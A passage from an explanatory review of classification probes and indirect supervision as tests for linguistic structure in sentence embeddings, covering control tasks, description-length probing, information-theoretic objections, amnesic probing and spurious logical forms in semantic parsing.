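# Indirect supervision and classifier probes as tests for structure in neural representations

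## Sentence embeddings, probes and what counts as structure

A classification probe is a small classifier trained on a neural network's internal vectors to test whether they carry information about some property of the input, such as the tense of a sentence or whether its subject is plural. The researcher chooses the property and supplies the labels. In indirect supervision, a system has to pick the right answer from a set of contrasting candidates without labels for the property, but it needs information about the property to pick well. Both methods address the difficulty of finding out what a trained network has extracted from text. The network stores this information in long lists of numbers that nobody designed, and good performance at translation or question answering does not show what those numbers contain.

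Much of the research on the two methods concerns sentence embeddings, the fixed-length vectors that language models use to represent whole sentences. The experiments are mainly from 2018 to 2024, and most use small encoder models, which convert text into vectors instead of generating a continuation.

### From a sentence to one vector

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best known of these encoders. BERT is a transformer, a network that processes all parts of a text in parallel. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000, and gives each token a vector that combines its identity with its position. The base version has 110 million parameters, and its vectors have 768 numbers each and pass through twelve layers. In each layer, the attention mechanism updates every token's vector by adding a weighted mixture of information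 from the tokens to the left and right. After the last layer, the vector at the word "computers" depends on the entire sentence around it.

The network therefore outputs ten or a few more vectors for a ten-word sentence, and more for a longer one. Pooling reduces them to one vector of constant length. BERT places an artificial token, which stands for no word, in front of every input, and the final vector of this token can serve as a summary of the whole input. RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, lacks that token, but its beginning-of-sentence marker can be used in the same way, as *DefSent* (2021) explains. The alternative is to average all the token vectors, number by number.

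The way a sentence embedding is computed affects how well it matches human judgments of relatedness. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, took sentence pairs that people had rated for relatedness and measured the rank correlation between the ratings and the cosine similarity of the embeddings. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. On a scale where 100 is a perfect correlation, BERT's first-token vector averaged 29.19 over seven datasets, and the mean of its token vectors averaged 54.81. Averaging GloVe vectors, an older kind that gives each word one vector regardless of context, reached 61.32.

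BERT's training explains part of the weakness. The network learns mostly by guessing hidden words, which shapes the vectors at word positions. The first token's vector only has to indicate whether one passage followed another in the original text, and Devlin and colleagues note that it is not a meaningful sentence representation until further training adapts it. A vector that does poorly on similarity of meaning may still carry grammatical structure, however. Nastase and Merlo (2024), in *Are there identifiable structural parts in the sentence embedding whole?*, looked for such structure in the unadapted first-token vector of Electra, another encoder with 768 numbers per vector. They chose Electra because they judged its sentence-level training signal to be stronger. As *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023) describes, in Electra's training a small generator replaces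 some words with plausible substitutes, and a larger discriminator marks every token as original or substitute. Only the discriminator is used afterwards.

Neither kind of training assigns a meaning to any individual number in the embedding. Suppose an embedding had just two numbers, and that a plural subject added 1 to both, while past tense added 1 to the first and subtracted 1 from the second. A singular present-tense sentence would be at (0, 0), a plural present one at (1, 1), a singular past one at (1, −1) and a plural past one at (2, 0). The first number is 1 for both the plural present and the singular past sentence, so on its own it identifies neither property. Combinations of the two numbers identify both. Their sum is 2 when the subject is plural and 0 when it is singular, and the first minus the second is 2 when the tense is past and 0 when it is present.

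Real embeddings are probably messier. Nastase and Merlo start from the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions because each dimension contributes to several features. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in small artificial networks in 2022. Nastase and Merlo also cite Nikolaev and Padó, who found that BERT's sentence embeddings are highly redundant and carry more information about shallow properties such as length than about syntax. It was therefore unclear whether the embeddings encoded a given piece of structure.

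### Chunks and the fourteen patterns

The structure in question is modest. A chunk is a short phrase, such as a noun, verb or prepositional phrase, that counts as one unit of the sentence. Take "The computers with the program of the experiment are broken". It has four chunks: the noun phrase "The computers", the prepositional phrases "with the program" and "of the experiment", and the verb phrase "are broken". Its chunk pattern is the sequence of these chunks with the grammatical number of each: plural noun phrase, singular prepositional phrase, singular prepositional phrase, plural verb phrase. (A prepositional phrase takes the number of the noun inside it.)

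The pattern doesn't depend on the particular words, so "The keys to the door of the house are missing" has the same one. It also leaves out part of the grammar, since it shows that "of the experiment" comes third but not that it belongs with "the program". It does capture a relation between distant words. The verb is plural because "computers" is plural, even though two singular nouns come between them and agreement with the nearer one would give "is".

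Nastase and Merlo built their French and English sentences from lists of ready-made phrases, so they knew each sentence's pattern in advance. Each sentence has a noun phrase and a verb phrase that agrees with it, with up to two prepositional phrases between them. Since the noun phrase determines whether the verb is singular or plural, only the noun phrase and the k prepositional phrases can vary independently in number, which gives 2^(k+1) patterns.

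| Prepositional phrases | Patterns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | The computer is broken. |
| One | 4 | The computers with the program are broken. |
| Two | 8 | The computers with the program of the experiment are broken. |

The total is 2 + 4 + 8 = 14. If the verb could vary freely there would be 28, half of them ungrammatical.

### How a probe works

To probe for these patterns, a researcher first freezes the language model so that the experiment cannot change it. The researcher then runs many sentences through the model and stores each embedding with a label, here one of the fourteen patterns, before splitting the labelled embeddings into separate sets for training, tuning the settings and testing.

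The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies the embedding h by a table of weights W and adds a constant for each label, b, to get fourteen scores, Wh + b, then predicts the label with the highest score. With 768 numbers in the embedding and fourteen labels, the probe has 10,766 adjustable values. Training gradually changes them to give the correct label more probability. The last step is to run the trained probe on the held-out sentences and count how often it is right.

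*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes probing in terms of two functions. The original network f produces the vector f_l(x) for an input x at layer l, and the probe g maps that vector to a property z. The probe's score depends on both functions and on the data used for each. Most classifiers are built to be accurate on new cases, but *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) describes a probe's purpose as quantifying how easy a property is to decode.

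A score means little without its chance level, the score that guessing would give. Chance is 50% for two equally common labels, about 7% for fourteen, and 12.5% for a choice among eight candidates. Some experiments report F1 instead of accuracy. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the system's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of the actual positives that it finds). When a system picks exactly one candidate and exactly one is correct, F1 for the correct class equals accuracy.

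The method goes back to 2015 work on word vectors by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues. *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) introduced the standard set of tests for sentences, which was distributed with SentEval, a toolkit for evaluating sentence embeddings. The set has ten tasks, each with 100,000 sentences for training, 10,000 for tuning and 10,000 for testing, divided equally among the labels. In the tasks on tense, subject number and object number, the words that carry the answer never appear in both training and test sentences, so the probe cannot succeed by memorising them.

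The encoders of 2018 were recurrent and convolutional networks, not transformers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for a plain average of word vectors and for a recurrent encoder, before any training and after training on English–French translation.

| What the probe must tell | Commonest label | Word average | Untrained encoder | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of six length ranges the sentence falls in | 20.0 | 66.6 | 73.3 | 80.1 |
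| Which of 1,000 listed words it contains | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 |
| Depth of its syntactic tree | 17.9 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 |
| Sequence of its top-level constituents | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 |
| Whether two adjacent words are in reverse order | 50.0 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 |
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| Number of the subject | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 |
| Number of the object | 50.0 | 79.8 | 81.9 | 89.1 |
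| Whether an intruder replaces a noun or verb | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 |
| Whether its two clauses are in reverse order | 50.0 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 75.4 |

The subject number and top-level constituent tasks come closest to chunk patterns, but neither tests for the same information. The constituent task treats "The computers with the program of the experiment" as a single noun phrase, so all fourteen patterns would fall into one of its classes.

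Even an untrained encoder, with random weights and pretrained word vectors, lets a probe identify the subject's number in 85.8% of cases, and training on translation adds less than five percentage points. High accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the encoder learned the property. The labels come from an automatic parser, which also makes mistakes. When one of the researchers checked 200 sentences per task, the parser was right on 84% of the constituent sequences and 88% of the subject numbers. Scores above those levels probably include some agreement with the parser's mistakes.

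These figures come from a probe with one hidden layer, except for the word-content task, where Conneau and colleagues used a linear probe. Linear probes did nearly as well on most of the other tasks, with 88.1% on subject number, but fell further behind on tree depth. Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020) found that the setup mattered more. In *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, they tested seven encoders, including BERT, on nine tasks, using four types of classifier and between 2,000 and 100,000 training sentences. The type of classifier and the amount of training data could each change how the encoders compared, though neither changes the embeddings.

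### Decoded, encoded, used

Suppose a probe predicts the right chunk pattern for 95% of held-out sentences. One could conclude that the pattern can be decoded from the vector, that the vector encodes the pattern as such, or that the model uses the pattern. Each conclusion needs different evidence. Papers on probing have drawn all three, often using loose terms such as "quality" or "readability", as Belinkov complains.

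A probe's score is direct evidence only that the type of classifier used can decode the information. *Is Probing All You Need?* (2023) reports a case where gender information remained in BERT's word vectors after a linear probe could no longer decode it. A procedure for erasing that information reduced the probe's accuracy at separating stereotypically masculine from feminine words from 99.95% to 48.7%, which is about chance. But words with a gender association still tended to have neighbours with the same association, and the correlation between a word's association and that of its neighbours fell only from 0.638 to 0.601.

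Saying that a vector encodes a pattern is a stronger claim than saying that a classifier can work the pattern out from information in the vector. Encoding means that the vector represents the pattern itself, in the same way whatever the words. In 75.9% of Conneau and colleagues' test sentences for subject number, the subject has the number that predominates in the sentence. A probe that in effect counted singular and plural words would do well on such data, even if nothing in the vector represented "subject". It would probably fail on the example of the computers and their program, where singular nouns outnumber the plural subject. Better tests use data in which a structure is separated from the features that usually accompany it, or change the vocabulary between training and testing, but even these may not show that the vector encodes the structure itself. Nastase and Merlo designed their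 indirect method to avoid the shallow learning of a classifier, but they concede that chunk information may still be "assembled on the fly" from finer detail.

A probe that only reads vectors cannot show that a model uses the information in them, because that is a causal claim. Testing it requires changing the vectors and observing how the model's behavior changes. Belinkov reviews experiments of this kind with conflicting results. Giulianelli and colleagues adjusted a language model's internal states in the direction indicated by a number-agreement probe, and the model got better at agreement. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from the vectors and found that how well a probe had detected a property did not reliably predict how much the model's performance dropped without it.

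Sentence embeddings pose a further obstacle to testing whether BERT uses the information a probe finds. Researchers average the token vectors after the model has finished, so BERT never uses the average. It uses the last-layer vector of the first token only to predict whether two passages belong together. Editing either one cannot change how the model processed the sentence, so the test has to edit token vectors in earlier layers, which later layers take as input.

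## What a classification probe shows, and the objections to it

Suppose again that a probe names the right chunk pattern for 95% of held-out sentences. The step from that score to a conclusion about the language model rests on premises that papers on probing often leave unstated:

1. The probe predicts the pattern far better than chance on sentences outside its training data.
2. It gets the answer from the vectors, not from associations that it memorized during its own training.
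3. No other feature that accompanies the pattern in the data would lead to the same answers.
4. Information in the vectors is evidence about the network, and not only about the sentences that went into it.

If all four hold, the representation encodes the pattern. Anyone who wants to explain the model's behavior needs a further premise:

5. The network uses what it encodes.

Critics seldom dispute premise 1, which is a matter of measurement. They have challenged each of the other premises, mostly between 2019 and 2021, and Belinkov reviews much of that debate.

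### Probes that memorize

Premise 2 is doubtful because a flexible probe can learn a great deal from its labeled examples. A probe for parts of speech might learn to recognize each word from its vector and return the tag that the word usually had in training. It would be accurate, since most words nearly always have the same part of speech, but the vectors would have supplied only each word's identity.

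In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measure how well a probe can do by memorizing labels. Their control task uses the same sentences and set of labels as the real task but assigns each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label. If "dog" is labeled a past-tense verb, it keeps that label in every context. These labels follow no linguistic rule, so a probe can only score well by memorizing them word by word. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

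Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018 whose vector for each word depends on the sentence. In the first task, the probe assigned one of 45 part-of-speech tags to a word. In the second, it picked out the word on which a given word depends grammatically, as "the" depends on "dog" in "the dog". The control for the second task gives each word one of three arbitrary rules, which attach it to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The simplest probes were linear for the first task and bilinear for the second, with a single matrix of weights that combines the vectors of both words. The others had one or two hidden layers between the vectors and the answer. The table gives accuracy in percent.

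| Task | Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency | Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

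On parts of speech, the large multilayer probe scores 97.3% with real labels and the linear probe scores 97.2%, but with random labels the large probe scores more than 21 points higher. Its accuracy on real labels is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's. On dependencies, the probe with one hidden layer did slightly better at arbitrary rules than at English grammar.

The obvious reply is to use smaller probes. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely lowered accuracy on real part-of-speech tags and nearly quadrupled selectivity. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the usual way to restrain probes at the time, but it did not reliably help. But on dependencies, the harder task, the most accurate probe had two hidden layers even after Hewitt and Liang had tuned all the probes for selectivity. This suggests that a bilinear probe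 misses some information about syntax.

Selectivity can also change how the layers of a network compare. A linear probe tags parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first contextual layer (97.2%) than from its second (96.6%), but its selectivity is lower on the first layer (26.0) than on the second (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe can rely more on word identity in the first layer, where it is easier to recover because that layer is closer to the input.

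This explanation also points to a weakness in control tasks. The random label depends entirely on the word, so a vector that identifies the word also determines the label. A high control score may therefore reflect the vectors as well as the probe's capacity to memorize. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem when it replaced the separate classifier with a prompt to the language model. The method reached 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones, so it looked less selective than the ordinary probes in the comparison. Because its other tests suggested the opposite, the paper questions whether random labels keep the information out of the representation.

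Control tasks are also harder to apply to sentence embeddings in practice. With words, a probe can memorize the random label each word is given in training and use it when the word recurs in the test. Whole sentences mostly don't recur, so if each had its own random label, no probe could beat chance on new sentences, and the control would not show how much the probe can memorize. Belinkov therefore considers control tasks suited to properties of words and finds it less clear how to extend them to sentences.

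### Counting bits instead of mistakes

Choosing a probe by its selectivity requires searching over probe sizes and settings. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that accounts for the probe's complexity without such a search. The measure is the length of the shortest message that conveys the labels to someone who already has the vectors.

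Suppose Alice has the vectors and their labels, and Bob has only the vectors. Without a probe, Alice needs log₂ K bits to send Bob each label when there are K possible labels, or 3.8 bits for the fourteen chunk patterns. If they share a trained probe, she needs −log₂ p bits to send a label to which the probe assigns probability p. That is 0.07 bits when the probe assigns the correct pattern a probability of 0.95, and 6.6 bits when it assigns 0.01.

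But Bob doesn't have the probe, and a measure that ignored this would favor a huge probe that had memorized every label. The online code accounts for the probe indirectly. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels at the full price. She and Bob each train an identical probe on those labels, and she uses it to send the next 0.1% more cheaply. They then retrain on everything sent so far, and the total roughly doubles at each step until Bob has all the labels. The length of the whole message is

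L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels of block i + 1, given their vectors),

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. If a simple rule connects vectors and labels, the probe picks it up from a few examples and the remaining labels are cheap. If it has to memorize the label of each word separately, the later blocks stay expensive because they keep bringing in new words. Voita and Titov also used a variational code, which charges for the probe's weights directly and charges less for weights that need little precision. The two codes gave similar results.

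Code length can distinguish real tags from random ones even when accuracy is higher for the random tags. Voita and Titov trained a probe with two hidden layers to predict Hewitt and Liang's real and random part-of-speech tags from ELMo's bottom layer, where a word's vector does not yet depend on its context. The probe was 96.3% accurate on the random tags and 93.7% on the real ones. But the online code needed 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones, and the variational code needed 267 and 163. The variational method also prunes units that the probe doesn't need. It cut the two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 33 and 49 for the real tags, but only to 214 and 137 for the random ones. Across ten probe settings, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while code length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

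Code length also separates trained networks more clearly than accuracy does from untrained ones, which do surprisingly well on probing tasks. Voita and Titov replaced ELMo's weights above the bottom layer with random ones and trained a probe to classify phrases by type, such as noun phrase. On the first contextual layer, the probe's accuracy was 77.6% with random weights and 86.4% with trained ones. On the bottom layer, whose vectors carry no context, it was 75.9%. The online code took 1,149 kilobits for the bottom layer, 1,081 for the random network and 570 for the trained one. The random network therefore made phrase types hardly any easier to learn than the bottom layer did, while training nearly halved the code length.

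*Pareto Probing* (2020) treats accuracy and complexity separately and argues that probing should account for the trade-off between them, because either one is easy to optimize alone. A probe that always predicts the most common label is as simple as possible, and a very large probe may be accurate whatever the vectors are like. Description length combines accuracy and complexity into one number, which is convenient for ranking representations, but the number still depends on the type of probe and the data. It also doesn't show which features of the vectors the probe used.

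### Features that accompany the structure

High selectivity is not enough to show that a representation encodes a property. A probe that relies on a correlate of the property contained in the vectors will score well on the real labels and poorly on the random ones, so it will be selective even though premise 3 is false. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, still presents control tasks as the baseline for probe accuracy and takes high selectivity to mean that a representation "genuinely encodes" the property.

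The chunk patterns show how large the effect could be. The example sentences with no, one and two prepositional phrases have four, seven and ten words. Suppose sentence length always revealed the number of phrases in this way and all fourteen patterns were equally common. A probe that used only length would choose among two, four or eight patterns and be right in 3/14 of cases, or 21%, against a chance level of 7%. If it could also tell "is" from "are", it would halve each group and be right in 43% of cases. Neither probe would have found any chunks. These two cues could therefore explain a score of 40% but not one of 95%, though real data may contain other cues that nobody has noticed.

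Belinkov notes more broadly that a dataset only imperfectly represents its task. He adds that few studies had examined how the size and composition of probing datasets affect the results. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, suspect that a successful probe shows only that the vector encodes something correlated with the target property, not what that correlate is or how many there are.

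Besides changing the vocabulary between training and testing, researchers can answer this objection by balancing a suspect feature across the labels or holding it constant. Where that isn't possible, they can use a control that keeps the feature and destroys everything else. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) includes a control of this kind for larger and more recent models. Its probes take an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning and predict whether patching (transplanting that state into another run) will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do fairly well just by detecting the state's position.

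The control shuffles successes and failures among states at the same position. Position still predicts the label as well as before, but nothing else about a state predicts it. The study scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. For chunk patterns, the equivalent would be to shuffle the labels among sentences with the same number of chunks. This kind of control also avoids the difficulty with sentences, because the control probe has a real regularity to learn. However, it accounts only for correlates that the researcher has thought of.

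### Information that was already in the sentence

The objection to premise 4 is theoretical. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) treated probing as a way to measure how much information a representation holds about a linguistic property. They then argued that the answer can be worked out without any experiment.

They define the amount as mutual information. Let T be the label and R the representation. The entropy H(T) is the average uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has the vector. The mutual information is the difference:

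I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

With fourteen equally common chunk patterns, the entropy H(T) is 3.8 bits. A vector that determines the pattern leaves no uncertainty about it, so the vector carries all 3.8 bits.

The network computes the representation R from the sentence S by a fixed procedure, so R cannot contain information about T that S lacks. This is the data-processing inequality, and it gives I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R). To prove the reverse inequality, Pimentel and colleagues assume that the network never gives two sentences the same representation. They consider this a mild assumption because there are only countably many sentences, while the vectors come from an uncountable space, so an exact coincidence is vanishingly unlikely. (They set aside the limited precision of computer arithmetic.) If every representation is unique, some function recovers the sentence from it, and applying the data-processing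 inequality to that function gives I(T; R) ≥ I(T; S). The two quantities must therefore be equal, so BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the plain text does.

Pimentel and colleagues state the theorem for the sequence of word vectors and note that the reasoning extends to a single vector. It also holds for a sentence embedding, as long as no two sentences share the same one. It would hold even if someone numbered all sentences at random and used the numbers as embeddings. Each number would identify one sentence and therefore its chunk pattern, so a perfect probe with a complete list of sentences would never make a mistake, even though nobody would say that the numbers represent grammar.

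The same framework implies, contrary to Hewitt and Liang's advice, that a researcher who wants to measure information should use the most accurate probe available, however complex. A real probe q gives only a lower bound on the information, I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R), where H_q is the probe's average cross-entropy in bits per label. Better predictions bring the bound closer to the true value. Pimentel and colleagues see no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes the structure. They also see no reason to penalize memorization, since learning a language involves memorizing words.

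They tested how much more information they could recover from multilingual BERT than from fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every context. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was initially 3.61 bits. It fell to 0.39 bits with fastText and 0.23 with BERT, a difference of 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. BERT gave more information about part of speech than fastText in only five of eleven languages. When the probe had to label the grammatical relation between two words, which depends more on context, BERT gave more information in all eleven, but the gain was at most about 12%.

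In the other six languages, the estimated gain on parts of speech was slightly negative. In theory the gain cannot be negative, because BERT's vector identifies the word and a perfect probe could use it to look up the word's fastText vector. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative values to the difficulty of learning such functions from a finite training set. Their own experiment therefore measured both the amount of information and how hard it was to extract.

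That leaves ease of extraction to measure, which Pimentel and colleagues recommend that future work define rigorously. Voita and Titov's description length is one candidate. It would be very long for the random sentence numbers, because patterns learned from some sentences would not help with the next, and short for a good embedding. The dispute over probe size then seems to be more about what to measure than about facts. A large probe is right for estimating how much information is present, while a probe of known, limited power is right for judging how accessible that information is. In practice, the two camps' criteria may differ little. Belinkov reports that Zhu and Rudzicz found Hewitt and Liang's control tasks almost equivalent to Pimentel and colleagues' comparison with simpler vectors.

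A narrower version of premise 4 still holds. A large difference between how easily information can be extracted from the network's vectors and from the words alone is evidence about the network, although the mere presence of that information in the vectors is not.

### Properties that the network did not need

Premise 5 links encoding to use. Ravichander and colleagues trained encoders on data in which tense could not help with the task, to test whether a network's vectors contain tense because the network needed it.

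The task was natural language inference, where a system reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They kept only the 69,652 training pairs, out of 392,702, in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it could not help a system choose among the three answers. For comparison, they trained the same encoders on the same number of pairs drawn from the full collection. A probe then had to classify ordinary sentences as past or present tense, with a chance level of 50%.

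With the simplest encoder, which adds up word vectors, the probe reached 82.2% after past-tense training and 82.4% after unrestricted training. With a recurrent encoder that averages its states, it reached 82.8% and 82.9%. Results were similar for subject number and object number, where the restricted encoders usually scored less than three points lower and sometimes scored higher.

Much of the tense information came from pretrained word vectors. When the simplest encoder started from random word vectors instead and was trained on the full collection, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 83.7% to 60.1%. Pretrained vectors don't explain the whole result, since 60% is still above chance and restricted training again made hardly any difference. In an artificial task, an encoder had to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. A probe could detect whether a string contained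 the letter c with accuracy well above chance, even when Ravichander and colleagues had scattered it at random. Smaller encoders retained less of this useless information.

The result fits the argument from information theory. Training does not push a network with spare capacity to discard information that is unnecessary for its task, so finding a property in its vectors doesn't show that the task required it. However, the encoders in these experiments were word sums and recurrent networks, and Ravichander and colleagues left transformers to later work.

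### Removing a property and watching the model

To test whether BERT uses a property, *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed it from the vectors and checked whether the model then got worse at predicting words.

The removal procedure first trains an ordinary linear probe, whose weights pick out the directions in the vector space that distinguish the labels. It then projects every vector onto the remaining directions, so that this probe can no longer tell the labels apart, and trains a new probe on the results. It repeats these two steps until a new probe is at most one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. BERT's output layer then predicts words from the altered vectors.

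Deleting directions can do damage whatever they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted equal numbers of random directions. The table gives percentages, except for the number of directions removed from the 768 available. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words. (The figure is so high because the word to be predicted was visible in the input.)

| Property | Commonest label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words predicted, random removal | Words predicted, property removed |
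|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of named entity | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

The clearest evidence that BERT uses a property is for the twelve coarse parts of speech. Removing them lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 percentage points, while random removal lowered it by fewer than five. The result for dependency labels is much harder to interpret because the procedure removed almost the entire vector, and random removal did nearly as much damage.

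Phrase boundaries matter most for chunk patterns. A probe found them with more than 83% accuracy, but BERT predicted words slightly better after they were removed. The finding that probe accuracy does not predict how much damage removal does rests on these six properties, which are too few to reveal anything but a very strong correlation.

BERT may still use phrases. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the model may finish using this information before the last layer. When they hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries from the last layer reduced accuracy by 0.8 points for starts and 1.5 for ends. Removing them from the middle layers did the most harm, although the effect was small. A finding that information is not used therefore applies only to the layer and kind of input tested.

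The method removes only what a linear probe can find, so a property may survive in another form, as gender did in the erasure experiment in *Is Probing All You Need?* It may also remove too much, because the linear probes can use anything correlated with the label. As a check, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct labels back and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered for most of the properties, which suggests that the missing labels accounted for the damage, but only to 73.8% for dependency labels. They describe what they remove as an approximation of the property and advise caution about causal conclusions.

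Defenders of probing can grant the objection to premise 5, since a probe doesn't have to be a theory of how the model works. Amnesic probing begins with ordinary probes and adds an intervention. Some evidence also suggests that better measures of how easily a property can be extracted are better indicators of whether the model uses it. Belinkov cites work by Lovering and colleagues in which description length, unlike accuracy in the experiments on BERT, correlated with whether a model's predictions were consistent with a property.

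### What a well-controlled probe can establish

Belinkov concludes that probes cannot support absolute claims about the quality of a representation, but with good controls they can support relative claims about how extractable a property is. For chunk patterns, a researcher could use the same probe, sentences and labels to compare three representations: embeddings from a trained encoder, embeddings from the same encoder with random weights, and plain averages of context-free word vectors. The test sentences would use new vocabulary, and a shuffled control would account for sentence length. The researcher would report description length along with accuracy.

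If the trained encoder's embeddings gave a much shorter message than the others, that would show that training had made the patterns easier for that type of probe to extract. None of the four objections overturns this finding about the network. A linear probe can fail on information that a more flexible one would find, so a probe's failure would be less informative than it may seem, although Ravichander and colleagues consider negative results potentially more meaningful than positive ones.

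Either result would concern only the patterns the researcher had named. A probe with fourteen labels sorts every sentence into one of the fourteen, even if the embeddings group sentences differently. Belinkov counts this among the method's inherent limits and mentions one attempt to reduce it, in which Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020) let a probe form its own clusters while it learned to predict a given property. Some clusters matched familiar categories, such as whether a phrase refers to a person, and others matched nothing in the usual annotation schemes.

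The relative claim is enough for some purposes. An engineer who plans to build a classifier on frozen embeddings wants to know what that classifier can extract from them. Ravichander and colleagues point out that a probe can help here regardless of how the information got into the vectors or whether the original model ever used it.

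## Indirect supervision: learning a pattern that is never named

Indirect supervision trains a system on a task whose solution depends on some structure, without labels for that structure. A classification probe for chunk patterns trains on sentence embeddings, each labeled with one of fourteen patterns. An indirectly supervised solver might instead get one embedding and eight candidate sentences, and learn to choose the candidate with the same pattern, without any pattern labels.

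Nastase and Merlo chose this design because they hoped a solver would be less prone than a classifier to learn superficial regularities. Researchers had first adopted indirect supervision because labeling structure by hand was expensive. They soon found that a system can answer correctly without finding the right structure.

### Learning from answers alone

A semantic parser translates a question into a logical form, a small program that returns the answer when run on a database. Parsers used to learn from questions that people had paired with logical forms by hand. Few people could do this work, because it required fluency in a formal language. Liang, Jordan and Klein (2011), in *Learning Dependency-Based Compositional Semantics*, trained a parser on questions and answers alone. Annotators then only have to know the answer, not the database query that produces it (*Learning to Learn Semantic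 Parsers from Natural Language Supervision*, 2019).

The parser still builds a logical form for every question, but the form is a latent variable, which means that the training data do not include it. If the parser gives the form z a probability p(z | x) for the question x, the probability of the answer y is

p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x), summed over all forms z that return y.

Training makes the right answers more probable. There are too many logical forms to check, so Liang and colleagues alternate between two steps. They search for a limited list of forms that the current parser scores highly, and then adjust the parser to favor the forms on the list that return the right answer. The improved parser produces a better list in the next round. On two standard benchmarks, one with questions about US geography and the other about job listings, this parser outperformed the best existing systems, including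 systems that had learned from annotated logical forms.

However, a wrong logical form can still produce the right answer. *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations* (Pasupat and Liang, 2016) illustrates this with a table of one athlete's results.

| Place | Time in seconds | Venue | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 47.12 | Hungary | 2001 |
| First | 46.69 | Finland | 2003 |
| Eleventh | 46.62 | Germany | 2005 |
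| First | 182.05 | Thailand | 2007 |
| Seventh | 180.32 | China | 2008 |

The question asks where the last first-place finish occurred, and the answer is Thailand. A correct logical form selects the rows with a first place, takes the last of them and returns its venue. But a form that returns the venue with the longest time also gives Thailand, as does one that subtracts 1 from the year in the last row and looks up the venue for 2007. Training on the answer alone rewards all three. *Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables* (2015) had already noted that such accidents become more common as logical forms become more complex. If the answer is a small number such as 2, a parser can reach it by counting the rows that share some random property.

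To fix this, Pasupat and Liang altered the tables slightly and asked crowd workers for the right answers to the same questions. For example, if the 2007 race had taken 170 seconds, the longest time would be in China, but the last first-place finish would still be in Thailand. The altered tables ruled out 92.1% of the spurious forms. The answers became a much better guide to structure once the data included cases where the right structure and its rivals lead to different answers. When a solver chooses among sentences, this contrast has to come from the wrong candidates.

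### What each kind of supervision reveals

*Learnability with Indirect Supervision Signals* (Wang, Ning and Roth, 2020) defines indirect supervision as any signal that has positive mutual information with the true label, which means that knowing the signal reduces uncertainty about the label. Whether a learner can recover the label also depends on what it knows about how the signal relates to the label.

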